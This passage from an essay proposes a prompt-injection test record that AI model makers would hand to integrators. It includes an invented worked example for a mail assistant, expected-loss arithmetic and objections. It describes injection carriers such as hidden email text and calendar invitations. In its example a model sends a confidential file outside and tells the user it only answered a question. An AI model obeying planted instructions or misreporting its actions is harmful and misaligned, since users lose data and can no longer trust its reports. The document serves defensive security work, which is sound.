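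A list of warning signs in the record helps the integrator decide what to log and when to switch the component off. David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks and the failures could reveal an attack at an early stage. A company that logs only completed actions would miss these failures. But an attacker who practises on a private copy of the component leaves no such trace, so a log without failed calls is weak evidence of safety.

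#### How to keep the record current

The record should name a contact so that an integrator who finds a successful attack knows where to report it. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about existing reporting channels. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the reporter accessed it, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The record can list the details a report should include.

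Longpre and colleagues also built a form that can send one report to several developers, which would suit an attack that works on several companies' models. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or quicker fixes.

Finally, the maker should date the record and list the events that void it. These include a new version, a different fallback model, a change to a safeguard, further training by a customer, and a new attack that is much more effective than those in the record. The date and list help the integrator decide when to repeat its assessment. Without them, a result can stay in a purchasing file long after it is out of date.

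Further training needs particular attention because documentation tends to shrink as developers adapt each other's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that the model cards of derived models on Hugging Face were about 5,000 characters shorter than those of the models they were derived from. Anyone who retrains a component and passes it on should therefore test it again and write a new record.

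#### What rests on a standard

Most of these fields have a counterpart in the 61508 Association's checklist or in the assumptions of use under ISO 26262. The right-hand column is an inference from tests of language models, because these standards were not written for prompt injection.

| Field | Counterpart in safety engineering | What prompt injection adds |
|---|---|---|
| Version, settings, fallback models | Identifier, variants and configuration | Every model that a request can reach |
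| Channels tested | None | The whole field |
| Attacker, attempts, scenarios | None | The whole field |
| Results | Failure rates and their range of variation | Rates per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards |
| Worst outcomes | Description and effect of each failure | The most damaging successes, however rare |
| Untested conditions | Limits on the conditions of use | An explicit list of gaps |
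| Roles advised against | Intended applications and restrictions | Roles described by what the component can read and do |
| Protections to supply | Assumptions of use, external safety measures | Approval, restricted recipients and similar measures |
| Signs to monitor | Inspection, testing and condition monitoring | Refused tool calls and unusual searches |
| Contact | How to report failures | The details that a report should include |
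| Date and voiding events | Document revision, issue and expiry dates of certificates | Expiry when a much better attack appears |

ETSI's voluntary standard for AI security directs developers to inform operators about threats they can't resolve, which supports the general idea, but the standard doesn't require this list of fields.

### Do people act on such documents?

There is little evidence that documentation makes AI systems safer. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 publications with empirical findings. It found many plausible explanations of how documents could help, but limited direct evidence of better outcomes.

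In one reviewed study, practitioners who received documentation about a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns on their own. Those without it often recognised similar concerns when the researcher asked. Both groups struggled to turn these concerns into a concrete plan. If integrators behave similarly, a record that only describes the danger will worry them without changing what they build.

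In another experiment, reported in *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) added detailed cards to 42 popular Hugging Face models that had little or no documentation, then measured downloads. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, while downloads of comparable models did not change significantly. In the other batch of 26, downloads rose by about 2% both for the models with new cards and for the comparison group, though a public holiday may have hidden an effect. At best, this shows that documentation attracts users, not that they chose a more suitable model or used it more carefully.

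In a user study, *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) found that interactive features in model cards helped people understand how a model behaved and what this meant for their work. Readers who understand a risk may still not act on it, for example by removing a permission.

Safety engineers have the same gap in their evidence. In some hazardous industries, companies write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) reports that research has not established whether safety cases improve safety. Enough data is hard to collect because serious accidents are rare, and industries write safety cases in very different ways. The paper *Safety Cases* examines which research methods could produce better evidence.

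According to Winecoff and Bogen, many practitioners read documentation only briefly and then ask the developers for details in a meeting. A furniture company usually can't arrange a meeting with the people who trained its model, so the model's maker should put the advice on roles and protections at the top and write the protections as tasks that the integrator can tick off. The integrator should write a matching entry, because doing so requires it to turn a concern into a plan.

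Makers also need a reason to produce the record. Winecoff and Bogen found that organisations typically give documentation low priority unless a regulation requires it or a client asks for it. Large customers could ask for the record before they buy. A small furniture company has less influence, but it would benefit if the maker then published the same record.

### A filled-in record

Suppose the furniture company's mail assistant uses a model called Larch 3.1. The model, its maker and all the figures below are invented.

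| Field | Maker's entry |
|---|---|
| Roles advised against | Sending messages without approval if the component can read confidential files. Running commands on a computer. We saw serious failures in both roles. |
| Protections you must supply | (1) Ask the user to approve each outgoing message. (2) Deliver outside text as tool results, not inside the user's message. (3) Keep our input filter on. (4) Remove invisible characters and block images that load from outside addresses. |
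| Version and settings | Larch 3.1, release of October 12, 2026, through our programming interface, with extended reasoning on. Larch 2.8 answers requests that our misuse filter flags. |
| Channels tested | Email text, subject lines, sender names, text attachments and results of a company file search, in English and German. |
| Attacker | An automated attacker from an outside company. It saw each response and tool call and could revise its attacks. It had practised on Larch 3.0, but not on these scenarios. We did not train on its attacks. It made 100 attempts at each of 60 scenarios. Fixed checks on tool calls judged success, and two people reviewed a sample. |
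| Results without the input filter | 180 of 6,000 attempts succeeded (3%), in 21 of 60 scenarios (35%, 95% interval 24–48%). The component completed 94% of ordinary jobs. |
| Results with the input filter | 48 of 6,000 attempts succeeded (0.8%), in 9 of 60 scenarios (15%, 95% interval 8–26%). The component completed 91% of ordinary jobs. Larch 2.8 answered 360 of the attempts and accounted for 30 of the successes. |
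| Worst outcomes | With the filter on, the component sent a confidential file to an outside address in four scenarios. In two of them it told the user that it had only answered a question. |
| Not tested | Images, calendar invitations, other languages, notes saved between jobs, tool descriptions from outside vendors, text that the user pastes, and conversations longer than 200,000 tokens. |
| Signs to monitor | Tool calls that your system refuses, searches unrelated to the user's request, drafts to new addresses, and several filter alerts from one sender. |
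| Contact | Our security team. Include the version, settings, access route, the text that the component read and its tool calls. |
| Date and expiry | October 20, 2026. Expires on April 20, 2027, or earlier if we change either model or a filter, if you train the model further, or if we learn of an attack that doubles any rate above. We will email registered customers. |

The intervals don't allow for a better attacker.

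The IT department can use this record to decide whether to keep the filter on. Turning it off would let the assistant complete 3% more of its jobs but would allow nearly four times as many attacks to succeed. The company should also ask about the fallback model, Larch 2.8. Attacks on it succeeded in 30 of 360 attempts, or about 8%, compared with 18 of 5,640, or about 0.3%, for Larch 3.1. If the maker let customers reject flagged requests instead of passing them to the older model, those 30 attacks would have failed, but so would some legitimate jobs.

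The record also shows that the company's original plan went against the maker's advice. The assistant was going to search all of the company's files and send replies without anyone reading them first.

### The integrator's matching entry

The maker's record ends where the furniture company's own knowledge begins. David C suggests assuming the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools. For the original plan, this would be the theft of everything Ana can open. The company therefore removes price lists and contracts from the file search, and Ana must approve each message. Its entry, again with invented figures, could look like this:

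| Field | Furniture company's entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Larch 3.1, maker's record of October 20, 2026 |
| Role | Answers suppliers' questions about deliveries |
| Reach | Reads the employee's inbox, delivery records and warehouse timetable. Drafts replies to any address. Cannot open price lists, contracts or staff files. |
| Maker's protections | Approval, input filter and removal of invisible characters and outside images: in place and checked on November 24. Outside text as tool results: in place, except for text that employees paste. |
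| Extra containment | The chat box rejects pasted text longer than 500 characters. The assistant keeps no notes between jobs and reads no images or calendar invitations. |
| Remaining risk | About $720 a year at the maker's measured rate, or $7,200 if attacks succeed ten times as often. A planted sentence could still make a reply wrong, and old emails in the inbox may mention prices. |
| Accepted by | The head of sales, on December 1, 2026 |
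| Next review | April 20, 2027, or earlier if the maker's record expires, the assistant gets a new tool, or somebody finds a successful attack |

The $720 comes from the formula for expected harm. The company expects 300 hostile emails a year and uses the 0.8% rate with the filter on, which gives 2.4 successful attacks. It estimates the damage at $1,000 each now that the price lists are out of reach, and assumes that employees catch 70% of bad drafts:

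300 × 0.008 × $1,000 × (1 − 0.7) = $720.

Under the original plan, with damage of $10,000 per successful attack and only 10% of it prevented or reversed, the component would have cost an expected $21,600 a year. The model is the same, so nearly all of the improvement comes from what the company did.

The company can also work out when it would have to reconsider. If it accepts a loss of up to $1,000 a year, the success rate can rise to about 1.1%. The measured rate is 0.8%, so a moderately better attacker would push the loss over the limit. Turning off the filter would too, because the success rate without it is 3%, which implies a loss of $2,700 a year. The head of sales might still accept the assistant, but should know that the margin is small.

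For a competitor who practises on a private copy of the assistant and sends only the email that worked, the scenario-level rate of 15% is a better guide than the 0.8%, though even 15% could be too low. Even if one such email were certain to fool the model, containment would keep the expected loss to about $300, as long as employees catch 70% of drafts written by a skilled attacker. That catch rate is the weakest assumption in the entry, and the company should test it by planting bad drafts.

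The head of sales, rather than the IT department, accepts the risk because the sales team would bear most of the loss. If the company decides not to follow one of the maker's instructions, the entry should explain why. ZVEI requires the same of integrators that depart from a safety manual.

### Objections to the record

#### It helps attackers

An attacker could use the record as a guide. The list of untested conditions for Larch 3.1 could give them the idea of hiding instructions in a calendar invitation, and the results show that attacks are more likely to succeed when the older model answers.

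A serious attacker can learn most of what the record contains by buying access to the model and experimenting, but an ordinary integrator can't afford to. Keeping the record secret would therefore hide more from customers than from attackers. The furniture company, for example, blocked calendar invitations after consulting the list of untested conditions, and might not have thought to do so otherwise.

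The maker can also describe attacks without publishing text that works. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) divides an injection into seven parts, including the carrier, the method of concealment, the payload and the return channel for stolen data. McHugh, of the security company Preamble, argues for labelling attacks by the attacker's goal, because the same attack can be worded in many ways. A maker could write "an email with hidden text makes the assistant attach a file to its reply", which is enough for an integrator to restrict attachments.

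*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) offers an example of how to share test details at two levels of access. The public material contains the method, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary figures. Full transcripts go only to the affected companies and to reviewers who agree to keep them confidential. A cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint, can prove to reviewers that nobody has altered the data.

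The objection holds for working attacks and for a newly discovered weakness that the maker can fix within weeks. In those cases the maker should delay publishing the details and tell customers which protection to add in the meantime. The objection is a poor reason to withhold success rates or the list of channels.

#### It is out of date on publication

Attackers keep improving their attacks after the maker publishes its record. The tests with the stronger version of Shade showed that a better attacker can make a published rate badly wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

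An expiry date and a list of voiding events reduce this problem, provided the maker contacts its customers. Some fields also go out of date faster than others. A new attack can make the success rate obsolete immediately, but the advice to require approval for outgoing messages remains sound, and the furniture company could rely on it without any of the numbers in the record.

While the model and its safeguards are unchanged, the integrator can also treat an old rate as a minimum for what a skilled attacker could achieve. The objection therefore applies only to records that present their rates as a forecast rather than as the results of a dated test.

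#### Figures from different makers aren't comparable

Buyers will want to compare records from different makers. Suppose one maker reports an attack success rate of 1% and another reports 15%. If the first used old attacks and counted attempts, while the second used an adaptive attacker and counted scenarios, the second maker's model could easily be more resistant.

Results for AI models in general are hard to compare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results and found that, for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported results. They could compare figures from different organisations for the same model, benchmark and measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the figures differed by more than a 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't allow for sampling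 error, but the details needed to explain them were usually missing. No result from a test of agents included the test plan and limits that Reuel and colleagues looked for.

The record supplies those details, so a buyer can at least see why two figures differ. It also lets an integrator compare results within one maker's tests, such as with and without a filter, which is often the comparison it needs after buying a model. But the details don't make different makers' results comparable. For a fair comparison between makers, an independent tester would have to run equally strong attacks on each model, with the same scenarios and number of attempts. Until such testing is common, this objection stands, and buyers shouldn't rank models by the rates in their makers' records.

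#### A low number invites misplaced trust

The furniture company's managers may remember "0.8%" and forget the rest of the table. Safety engineers have the same problem with certificates, which summarise a part's performance in a page or two. The 61508 Association warns that a certificate's figures may be a best case and that the small print can make an impressive headline meaningless. It tells customers to read the safety manual as well.

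A maker can make the reported rate harder to misuse by listing the worst outcomes beside it, rounding it sensibly, and avoiding a single overall score. It can also ask integrators to repeat their calculation at ten times the rate, as the furniture company did. If a system is acceptable only at the lower rate, its safety depends too much on attackers being no better than the one in the test.

Leaving out the attack success rate might not make people more careful. Without it, a buyer may rely on an advertisement or assume that a famous company's model is safe. The integrator also couldn't tell whether a filter is worth using.

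Still, this is the hardest objection to answer, because nobody seems to have tested how integrators respond to injection rates. The downloads in Liang and colleagues' experiment are somewhat concerning, since better documentation may attract users without making them more cautious.

Researchers could test this by asking several teams to build a mail assistant with the same model. Some teams would receive only a low attack success rate, some the full record, and the rest no information about injection. The researchers could then compare the permissions each team granted and attack the assistants themselves, so they wouldn't have to wait years for something to go wrong. If the teams that saw only the low rate built the least secure assistants, makers would have good reason to stop publishing the rate on its own.
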